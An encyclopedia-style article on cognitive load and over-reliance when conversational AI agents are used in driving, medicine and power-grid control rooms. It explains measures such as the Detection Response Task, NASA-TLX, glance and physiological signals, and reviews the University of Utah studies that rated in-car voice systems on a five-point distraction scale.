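# Cognitive load and over-reliance when conversational AI is used in safety-critical work

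## What cognitive load and over-reliance are

Cognitive load and over-reliance are two problems that arise when people use conversational agents, and they matter most in safety-critical work, where a missed signal or a bad decision can injure or kill someone. A conversational agent is software that a person talks with in ordinary language. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, and talking with an agent adds to it. Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong.

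A driver is following a slow lorry on a two-lane road, with both hands on the wheel. The driver asks the car's assistant for a sit-down restaurant along the route, then about parking there, then whether it is all right to overtake. The lorry may brake while the driver is listening to the reply. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) uses the restaurant and parking questions to advertise Gemini, the Google assistant that began to reach American cars in April 2026. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) records the overtaking question, which a volunteer in a driving simulator asked a ChatGPT-based agent.

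A doctor is about to numb a patient's shoulder with a local anaesthetic. An overdose can stop the heart, and the safe maximum depends on the drug and the patient's weight. Because the doctor is already wearing gloves, they ask a voice assistant for the limit while watching the patient and the heart monitor. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature* describes a product that answers clinical questions aloud, though its makers picture doctors using it on rounds or between rooms rather than while giving an injection.

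The third scene is a power grid control room on a hot evening. Demand is high, solar output is falling as the sun sets, and an alarm shows that a transmission line is close to its limit. The operator asks an AI assistant which procedure applies and what to do first. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from a US national laboratory, proposed an assistant for this kind of work. According to the paper, operators may have to find one instruction among several thousand pages of standards and manuals, and the North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages. The design leaves the final decision to the operator, but it also gives them one more thing to read while the alarms continue.

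### Main task, secondary task and cognitive load

The main task is the safety-critical activity, such as driving a car, watching a patient or balancing a power grid's supply and demand. Anything else the person does at the same time is a secondary task. An archived US government page, *Distraction*, divides the driver's main task into navigating the vehicle and responding to critical events, and the same division fits clinics and control rooms. A doctor, for example, has to place an injection and also notice a change in heart rhythm. A lapse in noticing is harder to detect, because an inattentive person looks much the same as an attentive one until something happens.

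A secondary task can still be important. A driver can put off choosing a restaurant until the next straight stretch of road, but the doctor needs the answer about the dose before giving the injection, and the operator's question is part of dealing with the alarm. The usual advice to drivers, to leave the conversation until later, is therefore less useful to people whose conversation is about the work itself.

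When a driver talks to an AI agent, both the driving and the conversation add to cognitive load. *Distracted Driving at Work*, a page from the US public-health agency CDC, explains that people have a limited capacity for attention, and anything else a driver does leaves less of it for noticing and reacting to danger. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that a driver in a long exchange has to remember what has been said, interpret the agent's prompts and compose replies, all while monitoring the road. How much attention this takes depends on the conversation, from a little for asking the time to a good deal more for comparing two routes by ear.

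The demands of the main task also vary from minute to minute. An empty motorway leaves most drivers with capacity to spare, but a busy junction in the rain may leave none, so a conversation that is harmless on the motorway can be dangerous at the junction. High load can occur without an error or accident. Problems arise when the two tasks together demand more capacity than the person has, or when the person is attending to the conversation at the moment the main task needs attention.

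### Three kinds of distraction

Distraction is the diversion of attention from a safety-critical activity to a competing one. *The impact of hand held and hands free cell phone use* uses a similar definition for driving. *Distracted Driving*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, instead applies the word to the activity that diverts attention, such as eating or talking to passengers. Under NHTSA's wording, a conversation is a distraction if it draws any attention from driving, so the word alone does not indicate how dangerous the conversation is.

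Researchers and safety agencies distinguish three kinds:

- Visual distraction takes the eyes off the main task, as when a driver reads a text message or a surgeon turns to a second screen.
- Manual distraction takes the hands off it, as when a driver reaches for something on the passenger seat.
- Cognitive distraction takes the mind off it. CDC's examples include arguing with a passenger and thinking about the next appointment, and neither requires the driver to look away or let go of the wheel.

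An activity can distract a driver in more than one way. Eating at the wheel is a visual and manual distraction, and NHTSA gives texting as an example of a distraction that is visual, manual and cognitive.

"Hands-free" means that a person speaks and listens instead of holding a device and pressing keys. This removes at most the visual and manual distraction, and often not all of that. Drivers can start Gemini with a spoken phrase, but also by tapping the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel, and they may look at the screen when it shows a map or a list of restaurants. The cognitive distraction remains because the driver still has to take in the answer, judge it and decide what to say next.

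Speaking to an AI is still a secondary task, which is easy to overlook because speech has real benefits. In robotic surgery, the surgeon's hands and eyes are both occupied, and looking up patient data normally means turning from the console to another monitor. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) offers spoken requests as an alternative. Ambulance crews interviewed for *Enhancing prehospital decision-making* wanted to call up treatment protocols by voice for similar reasons, and also because touching a handheld device risks contaminating it. For such workers, speech may well be the best option available.

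Cognitive distraction is also the hardest kind to see. A camera can record a glance or a hand leaving the wheel, but a driver deep in conversation may be looking straight ahead. *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile*, a fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, calls it the most difficult of the three to study and describes a prevailing assumption that hands-free means safe. In 2011, the foundation set out to examine the matter through experiments at the University of Utah.

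### Reliance and trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If the assistant gives the doctor a maximum dose that is twice the safe one and the doctor draws it up, the doctor is over-relying. The grid operator is under-relying if the assistant names the right emergency procedure and the operator disregards it, searching the manuals by hand while the line overheats.

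Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. For example, a driver relies appropriately by following the assistant's correct warning about traffic near a stadium and later, when the assistant wrongly says it is fine to overtake, checking the oncoming lane and not overtaking. If an assistant is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts everything gets 95 right answers, possibly more than they would have reached alone, but also accepts all five errors. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. The distinction hardly matters when choosing where to have lunch, but it matters if one of the five errors is a drug dose, even though the assistant is usually right.

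*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over-reliance differently, by comparing the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached unaided. A user over-relies by following the AI where it does worse than they would, and under-relies by not using it where it does better, as when a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. The two definitions usually give the same result, but they differ when the person and the AI would both be wrong and the AI less so. Accepting the AI's answer is then over-reliance under Raees and Papangelis's definition, but a sensible choice under the other. Raees and Papangelis's definition, based on whether the AI's answer is right or wrong, is easier to use in an experiment, because the experimenter knows the correct answer but can only estimate what a participant would have done alone.

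Over-reliance and under-reliance on automation predate language models. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. The older terms for these failures, misuse and disuse, correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

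Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is an attitude that can lead to it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, which draws on social psychology, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their attitude. An operator may trust the assistant but have no time to consult it, and a junior doctor alone on a night shift may distrust it but follow it anyway because there is nobody else to ask.

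Trust is also more general than reliance, because it is an overall impression of a system, whereas people accept or reject answers one at a time. A doctor whose trust exactly matches the assistant's record can still accept a wrong dose. Similarly, a worker who calls the assistant untrustworthy on a questionnaire may still miss its mistakes.

### How a conversational agent differs from a command-based voice system

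Cars have had voice control since at least 1996, when Mercedes-Benz introduced Linguatronic for the car phone. Command-based voice systems like this one respond to a fixed set of commands, each of which controls one function, and drivers typically have to memorise the wording.

Users can phrase requests to a conversational agent in their own words. In Agnihotri's example, a driver says that it is foggy and freezing in the car, and Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the defroster. The exchange can also run to many turns, with follow-up questions, corrections and interruptions, whereas a command system typically takes one instruction and carries it out. Users can also choose the topic. In the simulator that Bond and colleagues used, drivers asked about the speed limit and the penalty for running a red light, but also about astronauts' qualifications and a linear programming technique.

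*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) defines a proactive in-car agent as one that starts talking to the passenger about events on the ride without being asked. Researchers call an exchange that either side can start "mixed-initiative". *When2Talk* is about passengers in fully automated cars, who have no driving to do, but *ProVoice* (2026) applies the same idea to assistants that talk to drivers.

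Each of these features has drawbacks as well as benefits. Free wording means the driver doesn't have to remember commands. But with open topics there is no limit on how demanding the conversation can become, and when the agent speaks first, the driver no longer chooses when to talk. The errors are also harder to notice. When a command system misinterprets a request, it usually does something obviously wrong, such as playing the wrong song. A language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the listener may have nothing at hand to check it against.

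### Two routes to harm

An agent can cause harm by distracting a person so that they miss an event, or by giving a wrong answer that the person accepts. In the first scene, the driver may miss the lorry's brake lights while listening to a description of a car park. The description may be entirely true, so better answers would not prevent this kind of harm. The doctor who asks for a maximum dose may be watching the patient with full attention and still inject too much because the agent gave the wrong number.

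Cognitive load can also contribute to over-reliance, because checking an answer takes attention that the main task may already be using. An operator dealing with three alarms has especially good reason to verify the assistant's suggestion but little time to do it. Monk and colleagues, who work at Google and the consultancy Exponent, suggest that human-like speech and sustained dialogue with in-car agents may increase distraction and encourage over-reliance.

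A human passenger can fall silent at a difficult junction, which reduces the risk that the driver will miss something. Commercial in-car agents generally do not do this, according to *Vanishing point of attention* (Fredriksson, Yaici and colleagues, 2026), because they process speech with little or no information about the traffic around the car.

Most of the evidence on missed events comes from driving, more because of research practice than because of anything special about cars. Driving is common and dangerous, which gave governments and insurers a reason to pay for studies. NHTSA estimates that distraction contributed to 3,522 deaths on American roads in 2021. Phones and voice controls also reached cars decades before language models did. Driving is easy to measure, since researchers can log a car's speed and lane position continuously and stage a near-collision in a simulator without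 hurting anyone. An international standard for measuring drivers' cognitive load, the Detection Response Task, has the driver press a button at each light or vibration. Outside the laboratory, researchers have used cameras in volunteers' cars to compare what drivers were doing just before crashes with what they do the rest of the time.

Clinics and control rooms have had much less time to build up anything comparable. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the American nuclear industry announced an assistant for searching plant documents across its fleet only in August 2026. There are also far fewer grid operators than drivers, and the emergencies that would test their attention are rare. Research on wrong answers, by contrast, developed around autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers, where the worry was more that people would stop checking the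 machine than that it would talk too much.

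## How attention and mental load are measured

Researchers have to infer cognitive load from things they can record, such as a slow button press, late braking or a faster heartbeat. All of these can have other causes, as when a driver brakes late because of a bad night's sleep rather than a conversation. Whether a study finds any distraction can also depend on which measure it uses.

### The Detection Response Task

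ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), usually known by its number, ISO 17488, is the international standard for the Detection Response Task (DRT). Earlier standards dealt mainly with where drivers look, which is little help in testing a voice system that drivers hardly look at. The DRT works like this:

1. The experimenter places a small red light in the driver's view, either on the dashboard or on a stalk attached to the head, or else tapes a small vibrating motor to the driver's body. The driver wears a button on one finger and can press it against the steering wheel.
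2. The light or motor comes on every 3 to 5 seconds, at random intervals so that the driver cannot anticipate it. It stays on for up to one second and stops when the driver presses the button.
3. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts is a valid response. A press before 100 milliseconds is too early to be a reaction to the signal, and the researcher leaves it out. If no press comes within 2,500 milliseconds, the signal counts as missed.
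4. The researcher calculates the mean response time over the valid responses, and the miss rate, which is the share of signals the driver missed.
5. The driver also does the test while driving without the secondary task. The difference between the two sets of results indicates how much load the secondary task added.

At about 15 signals a minute, a driver gets only seven or eight during a half-minute exchange with an assistant, so researchers need many exchanges, or long ones, to get a stable result.

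Response time can mislead when a driver misses many signals. In this invented example, a driver receives ten signals while only driving and ten more while talking to an assistant:

| Condition (invented figures) | Valid responses, in milliseconds | Mean response time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 400, 450, 500, 500, 550, 550, 600, 600, 650, 700 | 550 | 0 of 10 |
| Driving and talking | 450, 500, 500, 550, 600, 700 | 550 | 4 of 10 |

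The driver's mean response time did not rise during the conversation, although the driver missed four signals in ten. The mean covers only valid responses, so it leaves out what were probably the moments of highest load. If the driver had pressed 2,400 milliseconds after each of those four signals, the mean would have been 1,290 milliseconds. It would have stayed at 550 if the driver had taken 2,600 milliseconds, because presses that late don't count.

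This problem occurs in real studies. When Monk and colleagues tested drivers on public roads in Maryland, the drivers missed 29% of the vibrations even when they were only following directions on a screen, and 52% during a very demanding memory task. Their mean response time rose only from 0.89 to 1.03 seconds. In another on-road study, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated*, drivers caught about 96% of the vibrations in ordinary manual driving. With so few misses, response time is more informative than the miss rate. The gap between the two studies is a reason not to compare raw DRT scores across experiments.

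Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, report that people respond fastest to sounds, then to vibrations, then to lights. A driver can also miss a dashboard light while looking in a mirror, so vibration is the safer choice when the secondary task involves a screen. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands of In-Vehicle Information* used vibrations and lights together, measuring cognitive load by how quickly drivers responded to a vibration and visual demand by the share of lights they noticed.

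The detection response task (DRT) gives the driver one more thing to do. In a simulator experiment, Stojmenova and Sodnik found that drivers held the same average speed with and without the DRT, but accelerated and slowed more unevenly with it. Their pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not change. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that, in a similar check, 19 people who drove a simulator without the DRT rated their workload about the same as people who drove with it. The disturbance seems small, but it would be harder to justify in someone caring for a patient.

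ISO also cautions that a DRT result does not translate directly into crash risk. A driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds may be under little cognitive load and still be in danger of hitting the car ahead. If the secondary task needs a key press every second or so, the driver may also respond slowly to the DRT simply because their hand is busy.

Boredom can also slow responses on the detection response task (DRT). Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, notes that researchers found slower responses when a car was partly driving itself but disagreed about why. Biondi's own team concluded that drivers were under-stimulated and losing vigilance, while others concluded that supervising the automation was extra work. Slow responses from a grid operator on a quiet night shift would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Biondi advises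 collecting other evidence alongside the DRT, such as ratings or brain recordings.

The DRT is also better at separating very easy tasks from very hard ones than at ranking those in between, as Monk and colleagues acknowledge. When two kinds of conversation get similar scores, they may be equally demanding, or the test may be too coarse to tell them apart.

### OSPAN and NASA-TLX

A 100-millisecond slowdown is hard to interpret without a benchmark. For very high load, researchers often use the operation span task, or OSPAN. The experimenter reads out an equation, such as "three divided by one, minus one, equals two", and the participant says whether it is true. The experimenter then gives the participant a word to remember, such as "cat". After two to five rounds, the participant has to recall the words in order.

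Driving without a secondary task marks the low end of the range, and OSPAN, which combines mental arithmetic with memorising word lists, marks the high end. In Monk and colleagues' data, drivers missed 43% of signals during a hands-free phone call, about 60% of the way from following directions (29%) to OSPAN (52%). The Utah researchers built a five-point distraction scale on the same principle. OSPAN is a reference point, not a safety limit. Almost nobody does anything like it while driving, and a much easier task can still be too demanding at a busy junction.

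Researchers can also simply ask people how hard a task was. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. In the version that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety describes, people rate a task from 1 to 21 on six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking it took
- physical demand: how much bodily effort it took
- temporal demand: how rushed the pace was
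- performance: how well they think they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt

A mental-load questionnaire is cheap and works in any job, but people fill it in afterwards and give one rating for the whole task. A nurse who was overloaded for twenty seconds of an otherwise quiet half-hour may rate the whole period as easy.

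Ratings and DRT results sometimes disagree. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short programs at a desk, with or without help from the Gemini chatbot, while wearing a vibrating motor and a response button. With Gemini, the students responded to the vibrations 11.2% more slowly, but their NASA-TLX ratings did not change significantly. They still responded 6.9% more slowly during a quiz afterwards, without Gemini. Slowed responding that persists after a secondary task ends is called a residual cost.

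White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice how much effort using the assistant took. That may be right, but the questionnaire was much less likely than the DRT to detect a small difference, because the students gave only about 120 sets of ratings compared with more than 8,000 DRT responses. The researchers discarded the signals that arrived during typing, because a student using the keyboard cannot easily press a button on their thumb. Had they kept those signals, the apparent slowdown would have been 13.5%.

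In an on-road study, Monk and colleagues used similar questions with a five-point scale. Drivers gave both following directions and a phone call a median mental demand rating of 1, the lowest possible, even though they missed far more signals during the call. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a conversation doesn't impair attention.

### Performance on the main task

Researchers also measure how well people do the main task. In the simulator experiment published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, drivers followed a car that braked at irregular intervals. Brake response time was the time between that car's brake lights coming on and the driver starting to press the brake pedal. Drivers took longer to brake when the secondary task was more demanding. They also left a bigger gap, which could have made braking less urgent, but their responses were still slower after the researchers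 adjusted for distance.

To measure hazard scanning, the same researchers had drivers follow a 2.75-mile loop of residential streets in Salt Lake City. The researchers chose 24 places where a careful driver should look both ways, such as stop signs and pedestrian crossings, and coders checked the video frame by frame to see whether drivers did. Drivers looked left and right less often as the secondary task became harder. This measure is close to what safety depends on, but it requires many hours of coding and a route with known hazards.

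Lane position is easier to record but harder to interpret. A driver who looks away from the road tends to weave, while one who is only thinking about something else may hold a steadier line than usual. A researcher who measured only weaving could therefore mistake mental distraction for better driving.

Results also depend on which part of the main task researchers measure. Nilsson (2022), in *Effects of cognitive tasks on car drivers' behaviors and physiological responses*, found that mental tasks did not slow braking when a car ahead unexpectedly loomed closer, but did impair behaviour at intersections. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), people did four tasks at once. As the load rose, they became less accurate at tracking and managing resources, but more accurate at communications. Judging control room operators' load by how well they answer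 messages could therefore lead to mistaking high load for low load.

### Glance measures

Eye-tracking glasses or video can show when drivers look away from the road and for how long. Mean glance duration is the average length of those looks. Total eyes-off-road time adds them all up over a task. Monk and colleagues summarise the American criteria:

- Both NHTSA and the carmakers' association set 2 seconds as the limit for a single glance.
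- NHTSA limits total eyes-off-road time to 12 seconds per task, and at least 85% of the people tested have to stay under it.
- The carmakers' association allows 20 seconds.

These limits were meant for visual-manual tasks, such as typing an address into a navigation system, where the danger is that the driver looks away from the road. NHTSA planned separate guidelines for voice systems but has not published them, so researchers apply the old limits to conversations for lack of better ones.

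NHTSA's glance limits fit conversations poorly. Total eyes-off-road time grows with the length of the task, and a conversation can last as long as the journey. In Monk and colleagues' study, drivers who followed on-screen directions for five minutes, with no conversation, looked away for a total of 16.5 seconds. This exceeded NHTSA's limit, even though following directions was the least mentally demanding condition. OSPAN, the most demanding, produced the shortest glances away, averaging 0.48 seconds against 0.58 for following directions. Drivers doing OSPAN also looked at the road for 19 seconds at a stretch, compared with 11 for those following directions.

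The task that took the most attention from driving had the best mean glance duration. Drivers under heavy cognitive load tend to stare straight ahead and check their mirrors and instruments less. A glance criterion doesn't count this against a task, and it can't show whether a driver looking at the road is taking it in.

Averages can also hide the long glances that matter most. Nine glances of half a second and one of three seconds have a mean of 0.75 seconds, well under 2 seconds, even though the driver once looked away from the road for three seconds.

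### Physiological measures

Signals from the body can be recorded without people having to press anything or answer questions. Mental effort widens the pupils and tends to make the heart beat faster and more evenly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often measure alpha power, the strength of activity at 8 to 12 cycles a second, and the P300, a brief response that follows a signal the person is attending to. The P300 tends to be smaller when attention is elsewhere.

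None of these signals responds to cognitive load alone. Pupils also react to light, and stress raises the heart rate. *Using Task-Evoked Pupillary Response to Predict Clinical Performance during a Simulation Training* describes a simulated cardiac arrest in a hospital. Participants' heart rates rose, and those with the highest rates afterwards had performed worse, but the rise could reflect alarm as much as mental effort. Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* that every physiological measure they know of reflects more than one mental state. The direction of change is also uncertain. They cite driving studies in which mental tasks raised alpha power, although it is supposed to fall as load rises. They propose recording several signals together and interpreting the pattern.

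The P300 has worked less well as a measure of load outside the laboratory. In experiments published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, it came later under higher load when people sat still in front of a screen. In the simulator, movement and electrical noise made its timing impossible to measure reliably. In a real car, its size still separated plain driving from the two most demanding tasks, but it was the least sensitive measure the researchers used. Rodríguez-Bermúdez, Naret and Teixeira (2025), in *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States*, recorded it in 14 military pilots in a flight simulator. The response shrank from one session to the next, which they attributed partly to the pilots getting used to the task, so a smaller P300 doesn't necessarily mean a higher load.

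Other signals hold up better. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, recorded 71 people on real highways on four occasions. They calculated how consistent each measure was from one drive to the next, where 0 means no consistency and 1 means perfect consistency. With the cars partly driving themselves, the results were:

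- alpha power: 0.96
- heart rate: 0.80
- heart rate variability: 0.72
- DRT response time: 0.69
- DRT hit rate: 0.62

These figures show that researchers can get repeatable recordings in traffic, but not that alpha power is the best measure of load. Any trait that differs between people and is stable from week to week, such as height, would score close to 1 on the same test, and some people have stronger alpha activity than others. The measures also correlated only weakly with one another, so they can't all be measuring a single quantity called load.

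### Can cameras detect cognitive distraction?

Driver-monitoring cameras are good at detecting visual distraction. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue, Distraction* (Zambrano, Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy for its system. However, the system defines distraction by head position and gaze direction, so it covers only the visual kind.

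Some researchers have tried to infer cognitive distraction from subtler patterns. *Deformable Pyramid Sparse Transformer for Semi-Supervised Driver Distraction Detection* cites an earlier program that combined eye movements with driving data and was right 81.1% of the time. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms could be false if drivers are usually attentive. If a driver were cognitively distracted for 10 minutes in every 100, and the program were right 81% of the time in both states, it would flag about 8 of the 10 distracted minutes and 17 of the 90 attentive ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. Changing light, blocked views and differences between drivers also make such methods less reliable.

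As of 2025 and 2026, cameras could not reliably detect cognitive distraction in everyday driving. *A novel paradigm for identifying eye-tracking metrics associated with cognitive control*, from November 2025, found that eye movements may be a useful indirect sign, but left real-time detection and tests with licensed drivers to future research. A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles*, recommends EEG and skin conductance for detecting cognitive distraction and cameras for detecting visual distraction.

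### Comparing the measures

The obstacles to moving these measures from cars to hospitals and control rooms are partly practical. ISO allows the DRT to be done at a desk without driving, but a doctor in sterile gloves has no free finger for a button, and hospitals are unlikely to want staff responding to vibrations during a real emergency. Simulated emergencies are therefore the realistic setting for the more intrusive measures.

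| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Use on a ward or in a control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRT | Slower or missed responses while a task is going on | Whether the cause is overload or boredom; small differences between moderate tasks | Moderate: a signal every few seconds and a button to press | Simulations; control-room desks if operators type little |
| NASA-TLX | How demanding a task felt | Brief peaks, and effort people don't notice or remember | Low, but it has to wait until the task is over | Both, after a procedure or shift |
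| Main-task performance | Late braking, skipped hazard checks, errors at work | Load that hasn't yet affected the part of the job being measured | Low, if equipment already records it | Both, but each job needs its own measures |
| Glance measures | Eyes off the road, patient or display | A person who is looking but not taking things in | Low with cameras, moderate with glasses | Both, but the 2-, 12- and 20-second limits apply only to driving |
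| Pupil size | Changes in mental effort or arousal | Whether effort, stress or lighting caused the change | Low to moderate | Control rooms with steady lighting; harder on a ward |
| Heart rate | Changes in arousal over minutes | Whether the cause is thinking, stress or movement | Low to moderate: electrodes or a wearable sensor | Both, but walking and lifting disturb it |
| EEG and P300 | Changes in brain activity linked to attention | Which mental state caused them; the P300 fades into noise as people move | High: scalp electrodes and careful data cleaning | Mainly simulations |
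| Camera monitoring | Head turned, eyes away or eyes closed | Most cognitive distraction | Low, apart from privacy | Possible at a fixed desk; difficult where staff move around and patients are in view |

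## What the Utah studies of in-car voice systems found

Between 2013 and 2015, a University of Utah group led by the psychologist David Strayer used most of these measures to find out how much attention drivers lose when they talk to in-car voice systems, none of which used a large language model. On the group's five-point distraction scale, a voice system that understood every word scored higher than a phone call, and some systems that misheard drivers scored even higher. Drivers also kept responding slowly for several seconds after they finished talking.

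### Eight conditions in three settings

The 2013 report from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compares driving on its own with seven secondary tasks: listening to the radio, listening to an audiobook, talking to a passenger, talking on a hand-held phone, talking on a hands-free phone, using a speech-to-text system for emails and texts, and OSPAN. Each condition lasted about ten minutes. The researchers ran all eight in three settings, with different people in each:

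- In the laboratory, 38 people did the tasks while looking at a cross on a screen, without driving.
- In a simulator, 32 people followed another car along a motorway.
- On residential streets in Salt Lake City, 32 people drove a Subaru fitted with cameras, with a researcher beside them who could brake.

The participants' average age was between 22 and 24, and all had clean driving records. Their version of the DRT was harder than the later standard one because they had to press the button for green lights and ignore red ones. Only one light in five was green, so each person gave about 30 responses per condition.

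The speech-to-text system was only partly automated. A computer voice read out messages, and participants could answer with five commands: repeat, reply, forward, delete and next message. Participants used the system as if it were fully automatic, but a researcher listened and entered what they said without mistakes, so there were no recognition errors to correct. Participants still had to remember the commands, because the program would not continue if they used the wrong one. Any load the system added therefore came from listening, choosing a command and composing replies.

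### How the five-point scale works

The results were in milliseconds, metres, microvolts and questionnaire points. The researchers combined them into one rating in four steps:

1. For each measure, they converted every result *x* into a standard score, *z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation for all participants, conditions and settings together. A score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average.
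2. They averaged the standard scores for each condition.
3. They sorted the measures into four groups (driving performance, DRT, NASA-TLX and brain signals), averaged within each group, and then averaged the four groups, so that each counted for a quarter. Where a low value means high load, as with glances at hazards, they reversed the sign. The result is *X*.
4. They rescaled *X* so that driving alone scored 1 and OSPAN scored 5:

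rating = 4 × (*X* − *X* for driving alone) / (*X* for OSPAN − *X* for driving alone) + 1

*X* was 0.187 for the speech-to-text system, −0.384 for driving alone and 0.725 for OSPAN. The system's rating is therefore 4 × 0.571 / 1.109 + 1, or 3.06.

Giving each group a quarter of the weight is a choice, and other weights would give other ratings. The 2013 report prints the average standard score for every measure, so the effect is easy to check. In this table, the second column gives the published ratings, and the others give the ratings that the same formula produces from one group of measures at a time:

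| Activity | Published rating | Driving performance only | DRT only | NASA-TLX only | Brain signals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Audiobook | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| Hands-free phone | 2.27 | 2.65 | 2.53 | 1.91 | 2.30 |
| Passenger | 2.33 | 2.68 | 2.79 | 1.56 | 2.91 |
| Hand-held phone | 2.45 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 2.11 | 2.81 |
| Speech-to-text | 3.06 | 3.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
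| OSPAN | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The radio scores low on every measure. Talking to a passenger ranges from 1.56 on the questionnaire to 2.91 on brain signals, so its published rating of 2.33 averages inconsistent results. The speech-to-text system scores much higher than conversation on driving performance and the questionnaire, but only slightly higher on the DRT and slightly lower than two kinds of conversation on brain signals. Since brain signals were the least sensitive measure, it is reasonable to conclude that the system was more demanding than a conversation, though how much more depends on how the measures are weighted.

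The passengers in this study could not see the DRT light, so they couldn't pause when it came on. This may explain why the passenger's rating is slightly higher than the hands-free phone's, despite the idea that passengers adapt to the traffic. In an earlier simulator experiment that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety report describes, passengers were free to help. Drivers talking to a passenger found their exit as reliably as drivers on their own, while half of those on a hands-free phone missed it.

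A rating of 3 means halfway between driving alone and OSPAN. It doesn't mean three times the danger of a rating of 1. The 2013 report acknowledges that nobody had mapped the scale onto crash risk, and it assumes only that risk rises with distraction. But according to the press material in the University of Utah's *Up to 27 seconds of inattention after talking to your car* (2015), the Foundation regards any rating of 2 or more as potentially dangerous, which would include talking to a passenger.

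### Composing replies and coping with errors

The 2013 result did not show which part of using the message system was demanding. *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile II* (Strayer, Turrill and colleagues, 2014) tested the parts separately, again in a laboratory (45 people), a simulator (41) and a car (40). Every participant did two tasks, each once with a recorded human voice and once with a synthetic one. In one task they listened to messages and could only repeat, delete or skip them, and in the other they also composed replies.

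The kind of voice made no measurable difference. Some earlier studies had found synthetic speech harder to follow, and the researchers attribute the change to better speech technology. Composing replies made a large difference, as these ratings show:

| Task | Composing messages? | Recognition errors? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple commands, such as changing the radio station | No | No | 1.88 |
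| Hearing messages | No | No | 2.18 |
| Hearing and answering messages | Yes | No | 3.08 |
| Finding a bank or restaurant through spoken menus | No | No | 2.83 |
| The same kind of menus with errors | No | About one every 70 seconds | 3.67 |
| Siri: texts, social media and calendar | Yes | Yes, as they happened | 4.15 |

Composing replies added 0.90 to the rating for messages, and errors added 0.84 to the rating for menus. The two increases are similar in size, but better speech recognition can remove only the second, because a driver dictating a message still has to decide what to say.

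The two effects also differ in kind. In the 2014 report's standard scores, about two-thirds of the increase caused by menu errors came from the NASA-TLX, with frustration rising most, and only about 4% came from braking and following distance. The errors clearly annoyed people and made them feel they were working harder, but there is little evidence that the errors made them drive worse.

Siri's rating has the same weakness. Participants used an iPhone 5 through a microphone clipped to their collar, and a researcher pressed the button for them, so they didn't touch or look at the phone. Siri sometimes gave different responses to what seemed to be the same command, called the wrong person, or made people start a message again because they couldn't edit it. Some participants disliked its jokes. Participants missed more DRT signals and reported more effort and frustration with Siri than with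 any other system in the study. Yet they braked about as promptly as when they answered messages on the error-free system, and followed the car ahead slightly more closely.

Two participants crashed in the simulator while using Siri, and the only other crash happened while a participant was using the menus. These crashes are a reason for concern, but three among 41 people are too few to compare the systems.

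Siri's score of 4.15 is also an extrapolation. The researchers did not run OSPAN again in 2014, but placed the new results on the old scale using two conditions from both studies, driving alone (1) and answering messages read by a synthetic voice (about 3). Siri scored above both, so its distance from OSPAN depends on the assumption that the new participants would have found OSPAN as hard as the old ones did.

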